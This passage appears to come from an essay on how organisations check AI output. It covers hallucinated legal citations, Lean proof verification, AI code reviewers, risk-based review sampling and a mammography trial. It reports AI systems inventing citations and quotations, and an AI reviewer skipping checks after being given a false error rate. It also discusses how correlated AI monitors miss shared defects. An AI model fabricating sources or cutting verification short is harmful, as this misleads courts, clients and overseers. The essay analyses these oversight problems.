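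Andrew Dietderich, a Sullivan & Cromwell partner, apologised to the judge in a letter of 18 April. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) quotes much of it. The firm had two compulsory AI training modules and a manual that told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". Whoever prepared the motion had not followed the policy. A separate citation review then missed the AI's errors and others that people seem to have made. The firm listed roughly 40 corrections across several documents, but many were to wrong page or volume numbers rather than invented cases.

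The other side's lawyers had to find the errors, and the judge had to deal with them. Above the Law adds that the liquidators, who were trying to recover money for victims of an alleged fraud, lost a couple of weeks.

American law already tries to make the sender responsible. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign every motion. By presenting it, the lawyer certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the motion's legal claims, among other things (Crushendo, *Rule 11*). *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes lawyers' duties of competence, diligence and candour as ones they cannot delegate. In March, lawyers before a federal court in Arizona claimed, among other excuses, that a clerk had filed an earlier version of a brief by mistake. The court held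 that lawyers who file a document must read the cases it cites and review their subordinates' work (Barago, 2026, *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*).

Courts can also make the sender pay for the recipient's time. In Oregon, lawyers whose brief contained AI errors had to pay the other side just over $8,000, based on a detailed billing statement. If we assume a rate of $400 an hour, that is about 20 hours of work. Gordon Rees voluntarily paid more than $55,000 in legal fees over invented cases, according to ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees*. These bills are better evidence of shifted costs than a survey, but they come from cases bad enough to end in a payment. They also include time spent arguing about the errors as well as finding them.

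Other losses are harder to recover. The federal appeals court in Chicago complained in March that false citations make judges do unnecessary work on "a case within a case", as Barago notes. Clients can lose even more. In a New York case this year, a company's lawyer ignored an opponent's warning about false citations, submitted more AI-generated material and gave the judge untrue answers. The court entered judgment against the company.

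Judges have also begun to blame lawyers who fail to notice an opponent's false citations. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a California dispute over a dog in which one lawyer cited two invented cases. The opposing lawyer repeated them without noticing in a draft order, which the trial judge adopted. That lawyer's client appealed because the cases were fake, but the appeals court refused to help him, partly because his own lawyer had not checked them.

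Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the Journal that lawyers used to check an opponent's citation only if something about it seemed odd. He thinks it would be a "slippery slope" to punish lawyers whose own filings are accurate, but agrees that judges now expect more checking. This extra work may be the largest burden that careless users place on others, because lawyers must check honest briefs too. If one brief in 200 contained an invented case and each brief took an hour to check, lawyers would spend an average of 200 hours for each such brief they found.

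### How common false citations are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps the main count of these cases. His database had 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). It leaves out false citations that nobody caught.

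The number of cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. The latest figures will probably rise as he finds more cases. He attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

AI use in the courts seems to be far more common than known false citations. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. The researchers calibrated their method on filings from Charlotin's database because existing detectors were unreliable. One detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

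Checking does not necessarily get easier when AI invents fewer cases. A lawyer can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist. Barago points out that AI now often cites a real case but invents the quotation, or cites a decision that does not support the argument. Somebody has to read the decision to discover either error.

### Whether the duty to check cancels the gain

Frey calls the work of making AI output trustworthy a "verification tax", and argues that it partly, and sometimes entirely, cancels the time saved. In law, this work could be substantial. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) sets out a lawyer's options when an AI's output takes a lot of work to check. She cannot rely on the output without any review, but she can decline the task, work without the tool, use it only for the parts she can check, check everything even if that means redoing the work, or check what she can and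 accept the remaining risk.

How much time the lawyer still saves after checking depends on what they would have done anyway. Suppose a motion takes 20 hours by hand, eight of them spent reading the cases it cites. With an AI draft, the lawyer still has to read those cases, and might spend another four hours looking for important ones that the AI left out. Checking then takes up 12 of the 20 hours that an instant draft could have saved, so the lawyer saves eight. For a short memo that consists almost entirely of case law, the AI might save no time.

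Specialised software has not removed the need to read the cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research systems that look up real documents before answering still gave invented or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. Those systems are now old, and current ones may be much better.

A lawyer who uses AI to write a brief gains more by not checking it, if they aren't caught. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers do check AI-written briefs, because the penalty for not checking costs them more than the check. Fines alone seem too small to make checking worthwhile. If reading the cases takes eight hours at $500 an hour, skipping them saves $4,000. A Californian court called a $10,000 fine "conservative" in 2025. With a fine of that size, a lawyer would save money on average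 by skipping the check unless the chance of being fined was above 40%. Fear of losing clients or a licence to practise probably does more than fines to keep lawyers careful.

Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of Charlotin's cases involve people representing themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer. These people have no legal licence to lose. Their unchecked filings burden the court and the other side, but also damage their own cases, and many of them would not know how to check a citation. Harsher penalties would do little to help them. A free tool that looks up citations in court records might do more. Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, builds such tools.

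### Research papers

Scientists who receive unchecked work can rarely charge anyone for checking it, so some have tried to limit how much they receive. In October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, a site where researchers share papers before peer review, began accepting survey articles only after they had passed peer review. Ma links the change to AI, which had made papers without new results quick and easy to write. The rule saves arXiv's moderators some work but leaves the checking to reviewers at journals and conferences.

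Peer reviewers face the same temptation as authors. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. An author who receives such a review may have to check whether its criticisms make sense.

Open-source software has had a similar problem with security reports. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a free data-transfer tool used on a vast number of devices, stopped paying cash rewards for reports of security flaws. He wrote on his blog that more than 15% of reports had once described real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% did in 2025, when AI-written reports were wasting much of his small team's time. Anyone could generate a plausible report in minutes and hope for a reward, while the maintainers had to work through the code to show it was wrong.

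## Whether machines can do the checking

The maintainers of curl would lose far less time to bad security reports if a machine could tell which ones were real. Machines already check some kinds of work. A proof checker can establish that a conclusion holds in every case, and tests can show that a program works in the cases they cover. An AI reviewer can assess almost anything, but its assessment may be wrong.

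### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs so exactly that a computer can check them. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains that he uses it mainly because its library, Mathlib, already holds a large body of checked mathematics. This is a complete theorem in Lean:

```lean
theorem either_order (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
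  Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line states that two whole numbers have the same sum in either order. The second line proves this by citing a theorem that Lean already contains. A small program called the *kernel* then uses a fixed set of logical rules to check that the proof leads to the statement. If a step fails, the kernel rejects the proof, however convincing it looks. The result covers every pair of whole numbers, which no amount of testing could do.

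Long proofs become quick to check this way. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. He and Anthropic's model Claude had written it as 17 million lines of Lean, with no version for people to read. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it would fill about 60,000 pages. Someone who checked ten pages a day would need more than 16 years. One kernel checked the proof in less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

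The day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, announced that they had full confidence in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was in Mathlib before anyone had a proof. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem he proved was exactly the one in Mathlib. Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

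Using several kernels matters because a kernel is a program and can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, points out that Lean has had a bug in its own logic checking. To pass, a false proof would have had to exploit a flaw in every kernel, and two of the kernels come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also ruled out cheating by adding a false assumption or tampering with the library. He used Claude to run the checks, but the kernels are ordinary programs, not AI models. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) quotes him as saying he is more confident in this proof than in any other he has encountered, although nobody understands it.

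### Whether it is the right theorem

A kernel's guarantee applies only to the statement in the file. Suppose the manufacturer wants a proof that its payroll program never underpays anyone, and the formal statement is that every payment the program makes is at least the minimum wage. A program that never pays anybody satisfies that statement, so a kernel would accept the proof.

The formal statement sometimes doesn't match the paper's claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. TheHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Xena's count that about 38 of 290 sets of Lean code, or 13%, do not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than this, but a reader who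 knew only that the paper came with a checked proof could easily have assumed that it did. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code, as one would expect if Lean prevents such errors, but three papers are not much evidence.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic both announced on 26 October, had a milder mismatch. The hypothesis concerns puzzles with *n* on-off switches and a long list of conditions, each involving three of the switches. Trying every setting takes up to 2^n attempts, so each extra switch doubles the work. The hypothesis said that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI's paper gives a method whose exponent, up to a constant factor, is

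n · log log n / √(log n),

while the exponent in its Lean proof is

n · (log log n)² / √(log n).

Both exponents shrink as a fraction of *n* as *n* grows, so either result refutes the hypothesis. But Lean checked the slower method, not the faster one announced in the paper. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted the difference within two days, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider read the formal statement and found it correct for the slower method.

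Anthropic left more of the comparison to AI. Its models wrote the Lean proof, other copies of the same models reviewed it, and models compared it with the printed paper, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Anthropic warned readers that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says", and kept the file containing the statement short so that a person could check it. A volunteer has since read both companies' statements by hand. Another, Carlos Toledo, used Claude to connect the theoretical machine in the Lean proofs to the ordinary computer in the papers. He adds that whether the Lean definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook one is still a matter of reading and has not been proved.

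People therefore still have to read the statement, but they can leave the proof to the machine. In the Riemann case, this reduced what people had to check from 60,000 pages to a definition that experts had already vetted. A release of 722 new theorems is harder to check, because someone who knows the relevant field has to read each statement. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, warns that people still need to verify whether its statements are faithful to the originals.

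Writing a proof in Lean used to take a great deal of human work too. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a step so obvious that Fortnow had left it out of an earlier explanation, but which turned out to be very complicated to formalise. AI is quickly taking over this work. Before Fortnow published the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a result he had used as an example of what was missing.

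### Correct results that nobody understands

A person can check every step of a proof without understanding why it works. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a difficult manuscript as a graduate student in 1985, until he felt he had checked all of it. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he could not give any.

How much this matters depends on what people want the result for. Catalini and colleagues count new mathematical proofs as *easy verification*, because people can safely use the answer without knowing how the machine found it. An engineer who needs to be sure that a control program never opens two valves at once may not need to know how the machine proved it.

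The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is different because its method is useless in practice. Szeider calculated that it does no better than trying every setting unless a puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches and conditions, which is more than any computer could store. But researchers still need to understand the proof. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers had assumed the hypothesis or a stronger one, and researchers now have to work out which of those papers' results still have support and whether the new ideas apply elsewhere. The site that hosts Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels the human understanding behind the paper as "some parts". Within days of the announcement, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs.

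Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song did this work before publishing. Their paper of November 2026 gives a faster way to find a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects a whole network with the least total weight. They credit AI with the main ideas and describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. Their readers get an argument that people have worked through, which Alpöge's readers lack despite having near-certainty. But each paper like theirs takes experts' time, so AI cannot increase the number of such papers as easily as the number of machine-checked proofs.

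### Code that passes its tests

Hardly any business software comes with a proof of correctness. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes writing an entire web application in Lean, but even there the programmer proved only a few things about it and otherwise relied on the official tests to judge whether it worked.

Suppose the manufacturer's analyst asks a model for a function that removes one-off gains and losses from a company's profit. The model returns this code, with two tests, in millions of dollars:

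```python
def ordinary_profit(profit, one_offs):
    for item in one_offs:
        if item > 0:
            profit = profit - item
    return profit

assert ordinary_profit(44, []) == 44
assert ordinary_profit(44, [14]) == 30
```

Both tests pass, and the second is the warehouse case. But if a company made $44 million after losing $10 million in a fire, its ordinary profit is $54 million, and the function returns 44 because the third line skips losses. A test that included a loss and required 54 would catch this, but its writer would have to think of losses. A model that wrote the test on the mistaken assumption that only gains count could make 44 the required answer.

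A proof would cover every possible list of gains and losses, provided somebody put the right formula in the statement being proved. Neither a proof nor a test would help if somebody left the warehouse sale off the list.

How often code passes its tests but is still wrong depends on how thorough the tests are, so there is no single figure. Suppose 40 drafts in 100 are wrong and the tests reject 30 of those. The reviewer then gets 70 drafts, of which one in seven is wrong. With the numbers from Lijo's worked example, the best checking time falls from about 19 minutes a draft to 14. The actual time saved per draft is probably less than this, because defects that get past tests tend to be harder to find. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, people at first missed most of these defects.

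### AI reviewers and shared mistakes

An AI model can review a supplier brief even though there is no formal statement to prove and there are few useful tests. The review's value depends on how many defects the model catches and how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose 50 briefs in 1,000 have a defect, and the model catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of the sound briefs. It flags 45 defective briefs and 95 sound ones. People who read only those 140 read 86% fewer briefs and miss five defective ones. But about two thirds of the alarms are false, so people may start to dismiss them.

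A second AI reviewer helps only if it catches defects that the first one misses. If two reviewers each miss 10% of defects independently, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they always miss the same defects, both miss 10%, and the second review is wasted. In general, when each misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is

m² + r · m(1 − m).

| Correlation | Defects that both reviewers miss |
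|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.2 almost triples the number of escaped defects. Two copies of one model were trained the same way, so the correlation between their errors is likely to be much higher. If the model does not recognise that an operating profit can include a one-off gain, a hundred copies will probably all approve the brief.

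Catalini and colleagues expect the same problem when the reviewer resembles the model that wrote the draft. In their theory, firms can use whichever is cheaper, a human check or an AI check whose cost falls as computing power grows. This makes more tasks seem affordable to check, but the AI reviewer misses the mistakes it shares with the writer. Suppose the AI reviewer of the 1,000 briefs shares so many of the writer's misunderstandings that it catches half of the defects instead of 90%. It now flags 120 briefs instead of 140, and 25 defects escape instead of five. A manager who watches the number of alarms would conclude that the drafts had improved, which is the *false confidence* that Catalini and colleagues warn about. They assume the strength of the correlation rather than measure it, so a firm cannot use their model to predict how many defects to expect.

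### Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer

Lijo studied how an AI reviewer decides how much to check. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received briefs that each gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, from filings too recent for the models to have seen in training. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking all nine figures in a brief took nine lookups. Lijo told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes, and was worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the briefs contained an error.

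The reviewer followed this arithmetic closely when Lijo told it the true error rate. At 2% it usually looked up nothing, and at 10% or more it always looked up all nine lines. It rarely looked up only some of the lines, although a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

When Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3% instead of the true 30%, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine lines than when it knew the true rate, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the time values in its instructions, the skipped lookups saved 21 minutes a brief but did 135 minutes of damage.

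The reviewer missed errors because it didn't look up the lines that would have exposed them. Whenever it looked up such a line, it corrected the figure, and all 16 escaped errors were in briefs where it had looked up none. Warning it to treat the stated 3% error rate as unverified helped little. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, it described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing. Lijo cites a similar finding about AI security reviews of code, where warning the reviewer about misleading information did not restore its ability to detect flaws, but removing the information did.

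This seems easier to fix than human inattention. An organisation can hide the writer's record from the reviewer or instruct it to look up every line. The lookups did not really take 3 minutes each, as the instructions said they did. The roughly 560 sessions cost $9.27 in total at list prices, or less than two cents each.

With all nine lookups, the reviewer caught all 25 planted errors. In a separate run, it changed nothing in 20 error-free briefs. Perfect scores on samples this small are still consistent with missing about 11% of errors and wrongly changing about 14% of sound briefs. The planted errors were also easier to catch than the warehouse sale, because each contradicted a line in the accounts. In the warehouse case, a reviewer that looked up the supplier's operating profit would have found $44 million, as the brief stated, and passed the brief.

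### When people can safely check less

In one case from the same experiment, people could safely have stopped reviewing. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 140 briefs with no planted errors. An ordinary program compared them with the filings and found no mistakes, which puts the error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence, less than the 4.5% at which review becomes worthwhile. The AI reviewer also found nothing to correct, yet using the two models together cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone.

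The comparison program was trustworthy because it worked differently from the model it checked. It read each figure from the companies' published data, so it could not misread a filing in the same way as Haiku. A Lean kernel has the same advantage when it checks Claude's work. The warning about false confidence applies much less to these checks than to Anthropic's comparison of its Lean statement with its paper, which was done by copies of the model that did the writing. The warning applies most of all when a model reviews its own output. In Ahuja's study, self-checking reduced the share of items that people had to review only from 49% to 44%.

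Many firms have started to use AI reviewers on work that they have no independent program to check. At the company that doubled its pull requests, automated tools were reviewing most of them by the end, and some firms have stopped human code review altogether. But an AI reviewer's comments are also AI output, so somebody has to decide which are right. That may be one reason why, in the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up.

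## Choosing which outputs people review

An organisation that can't review everything has to choose what people look at. It can pick outputs at random, or give each one a risk score and review the highest-scoring ones first. It can also limit what people and AI agents submit, or ask for evidence that makes each review quicker.

### Sorting by risk

Suppose a company's models produce 1,000 outputs a month, 50 of them defective, and its reviewers have time to read 200. Assume for now that the reviewers catch every defect in the outputs they read. The table compares picking the 200 at random with picking the 200 with the highest risk scores, which contain 70% of the defects.

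| | Defects found | Defects that escape | Defect rate in the 800 unread outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10 | 40 | 5% |
| Risk score | 35 | 15 | 1.9% |

Whether the company can safely leave the other 800 unread depends on how much harm a defect does. If each missed defect loses the company ten hours, a rate of 1.9% is above Lijo's threshold and would justify more reviewers. If each loses only one hour, the company could leave the rest unread. A good score therefore has to include harm as well as the chance of a defect, because a 2% chance of losing $1 million deserves a reviewer's time more than a 20% chance of losing $1,000.

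Now suppose the company switches to a new model, which makes the old mistakes and also puts a new kind of error into 30 other outputs. The risk score does not detect this error and ranks all 30 low. Reviewers still find 35 defects, so their records look the same as last month's, but 45 defects escape instead of 15. Retraining the score on what reviewers find would not help, because they never see the new errors.

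To notice the change before customers do, the company has to review some outputs regardless of their score. Say it reviews the 160 highest-scoring outputs, which contain 32 of the old defects, and a random sample of 40 from the remaining 840. Over ten months, reviewers would find about nine defects in the random samples with the old model and about 23 with the new one. But by sampling, the company misses about two defects a month that it would otherwise have caught. Sampling is also slow, because a single month's 40 reviews would find only one or two extra defects. A larger sample would take more time away from the risky outputs.

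*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates error checks in the main US food-assistance programme and illustrates the value of also reviewing cases the AI hasn't flagged. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target, and adding ordinary review raised this to 25. With an AI that flagged every detectable error, the numbers were 21 and 27. Ordinary review helps because it finds errors in unflagged cases, though some of the gain presumably comes from doing more reviews.

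### Code changes that skip human review

Code reviewers have long sorted work informally by risk, for instance by reading an intern's code more closely than a trusted colleague's. Developers told Newman and colleagues that AI has made this harder, because they often can't tell how much attention the author paid to the code. One said that every pull request now needs the scrutiny an intern's would get.

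Meta, the owner of Facebook, scores code changes with a model that predicts which ones will cause a failure in a live product. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause an incident, six times as many as flagging 10% at random would.

Meta uses the score to decide which changes can go live without a human reviewer. For most changes written by an AI agent, fixed rules first exclude sensitive code, such as anything covered by financial-reporting law. The change must then score among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if it comes from a set of agent instructions with a good record. An AI reviewer must also read the code and find no sign of risk. Approved changes wait for a set time, during which a person can still reject them. If a set of instructions has caused an incident in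 the past 60 days, its changes go to human reviewers.

The system has examined about 535,000 changes and merged about 332,000. Compared with other changes, those it examined caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate, and engineers reversed them a third as often. But Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random. Meta chose these changes because they looked safe, so they would probably have caused fewer incidents under any kind of review. The figures are some evidence that Meta can recognise safe changes, but they don't show that human reviewers would have found nothing wrong with them. Adams and colleagues also report that the system reduced the median time to finish a change by "over 330%", although no time can fall by more than 100%.

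A fairer test would have people review a random half of the changes that qualify to skip review. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* comes closer. Vercel, which sells hosting and AI tools to web developers, has Google's Gemini model label each change as high or low risk, and engineers can merge low-risk changes without a reviewer. They merged 671 this way and later reversed none. Of 513 low-risk changes that someone reviewed, they reversed two. However, engineers chose which changes to have reviewed and may have wanted a second opinion on the harder ones. Even with no reversals among the 671 unreviewed changes, the true reversal rate could be as high as 0.6%.

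Vercel also has some evidence that reviewers used the time saved to do better reviews. The average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. Large high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Reviewers still rubber-stamped about 12% of high-risk changes, as they had before. Only one change caused an incident during the experiment; Gemini had labelled it high risk and a person had approved it.

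The weakness of Vercel's system is that Gemini labels a change low risk when it finds no evidence of danger. Dangers of a kind it doesn't detect would therefore escape review, like the 30 new errors in the example above. Vercel had agreed to stop the experiment if reversals rose to three times their usual rate, but engineers reverse a change only after they notice a problem. People still chose to review 43% of the low-risk changes, which offers some protection, though these changes are not a random sample.

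Replacing the AI that does the sorting can also change which errors get through. Stark, writing for the software company Ona, describes a policy that treats a new model as a material change, which the head of product design and engineering must approve.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest test of sorting by risk comes from breast screening. In Sweden two radiologists normally read every mammogram, although only about five in 1,000 screened women have a detectable cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested whether an AI could decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

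The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists looked at the marks after reading the image without them.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to the usual two readers. The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

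| | AI-supported reading | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With the AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Cancers that appear between screenings matter most for safety, because they include the ones that screening missed. The AI group had 12% fewer of these, but the confidence interval ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be chance. The researchers had set out to show that the new procedure would not increase these cancers by more than 20%, and the result met that standard.

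The score worked so well because it concentrated the cancers in a small group of mammograms. In a safety analysis of the first 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, found that the 7% of mammograms that scored 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers found with AI support, while the 76% that scored 1 to 7 contained six. They estimate that at 50 readings an hour the AI had already saved 4.6 months of work for one radiologist, though they did not time the radiologists.

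The trial is weaker evidence for leaving work unread, because a radiologist looked at every mammogram and the score was used only to drop second readings. The marks on the images may also explain more of the extra cancers found than the sorting does, but the trial did not test the two separately. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have done harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

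Risk scores may also miss some kinds of cancer. Radiologists with AI found 31 lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, while those without it found 40, though this difference could be chance. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the trial's version of the AI with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version improved only on cancers that screening had already found, giving the top score to 93.5% of them, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of the cancers that appeared between screenings, many of which probably left no clear sign on the mammogram.

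The researchers could tell whether the procedure worked because they learned the outcomes. Laboratory tests confirmed each cancer, and two years of follow-up revealed those that screening had missed. The task was stable, with one AI version and one make of mammography machine throughout. The clinic also knew that it normally found about five cancers per 1,000 women without AI, so the researchers could agree in advance that they might stop the trial if the AI group's rate fell to three.

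Some office work comes close to these conditions. A company that processes thousands of similar invoices a month hears about many of its mistakes from suppliers, and can count how often its staff made them before it used AI. The manufacturer, by contrast, orders only a few dozen supplier briefs a year, the model that writes them changes every few months, and nobody goes back to find out which ones were wrong. It also has no record of how often its analysts overlooked a one-off gain when they wrote the briefs themselves. Investment recommendations and strategy papers have the same problems, and their outcomes take longer to appear. A risk score for such work may be better than choosing outputs to review at random, but the organisation would struggle to find out whether it is.

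### Planted errors

The examples so far assumed that reviewers catch every defect they come across. A manager can test this by planting known errors in some outputs, counting how many the reviewers find, and removing the rest before anyone uses the work. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors and find 30 real defects, the outputs they read probably contained about

30 / 0.6 = 50 real defects,

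of which 20 escaped. The manager needs dozens of planted errors for a useful estimate. If reviewers catch 30 out of 50, their true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 72%.

*EduPanel* (2026) tested how well experts caught errors planted in an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the ratings that were four points off, but only 29% of those two points off.

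A manager who plants errors that are easier to catch than real ones will be too confident in the review. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of planted errors but only 40% of real ones, and they find 20 real errors. From the 80% rate, the manager will conclude that reviewers missed five, when they actually missed 30.

Researchers who test AI reviewers have the same difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors ranging from subtle to blatant in scientific papers. Almost every system caught more of the blatant errors, so its overall score depended on the mix of subtle and blatant ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. In the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not count false alarms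 and does not know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

Someone auditing the manufacturer's reviewers should therefore change figures and also delete a few facts, such as a note about a one-off gain. Defects that reviewers missed in the past are a good source of realistic errors, although only those that somebody eventually noticed are available.

### Limits on what people and agents submit

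An organisation can also keep some work out of the review queue. arXiv, for example, requires survey articles to pass peer review before they are submitted. Meta limits how many changes each set of agent instructions can merge per day without review, so that one faulty set cannot add a large number of mistakes to the code. The limit ranges from 10 to 2,000, depending on the set's record.

A cap keeps waiting times down but does not by itself improve the work. The reviewer in the queueing example can handle ten pull requests a day, but 16 arrive. A cap of nine a day would keep the average time to a finished review at about a day, and authors would have to hold back the other seven. The company gains much more if they hold back the least useful ones than if they submit whatever they finish first, because the people who know the changes best are then doing some of the sorting.

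Intercom, which sells AI software for customer service, limits the size of the code changes its AI agent can approve. Its article *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that the agent approves over 19% of the company's pull requests with no human reviewer. The agent refuses large changes and requires engineers to break them up, because small changes are easier to understand, test and reverse. In a pilot of just over 100 pull requests, engineers reversed none of the changes the agent approved, but with so few pull requests, the true reversal rate could still be about 3%.

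Intercom also says that downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while the number of deployments doubled. So many other things changed at the company in those months that the improvement can't be attributed to the size limit. Agent-written code was reversed much less often than code written by people (0.53% compared with 5.39% for code that runs on Intercom's servers), but people may have been doing the harder work.

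Limiting how many changes authors may submit gives them a reason to make each one bigger, while limiting the size of each change means they submit more of them. If a 1,000-line change is split into ten harmless-looking pieces, possibly with different reviewers, nobody may notice that the pieces don't work together.

### Evidence that comes with the work

Reviewers can get through more work if some of the checking is already done. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, about 640 developers said which practices they had used or seen, and which two they found most helpful. Apart from authors checking their own work, the table shows practices that affect what reaches the reviewer.

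| Practice | Have used it or seen it used | Named it among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining what the author intended and decided | 36% | 26% |
| Accepting only finished work, for example code that builds | 41% | 15% |
| Blocking changes above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| Saying how the author made the change, including any use of AI | 18% | 10% |

These are opinions about what helps, and the study did not measure whether any of the practices reduced defects or delays.

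Asking for full evidence every time would waste effort on trivial changes. *Assay* (2026), a proposal for managing AI-assisted software, makes the requirement rise with risk. It gives each module (a self-contained part of a program) a score of

½ × min(1, changes in the past 90 days / 20) + ½ × min(1, modules that depend on it / 10).

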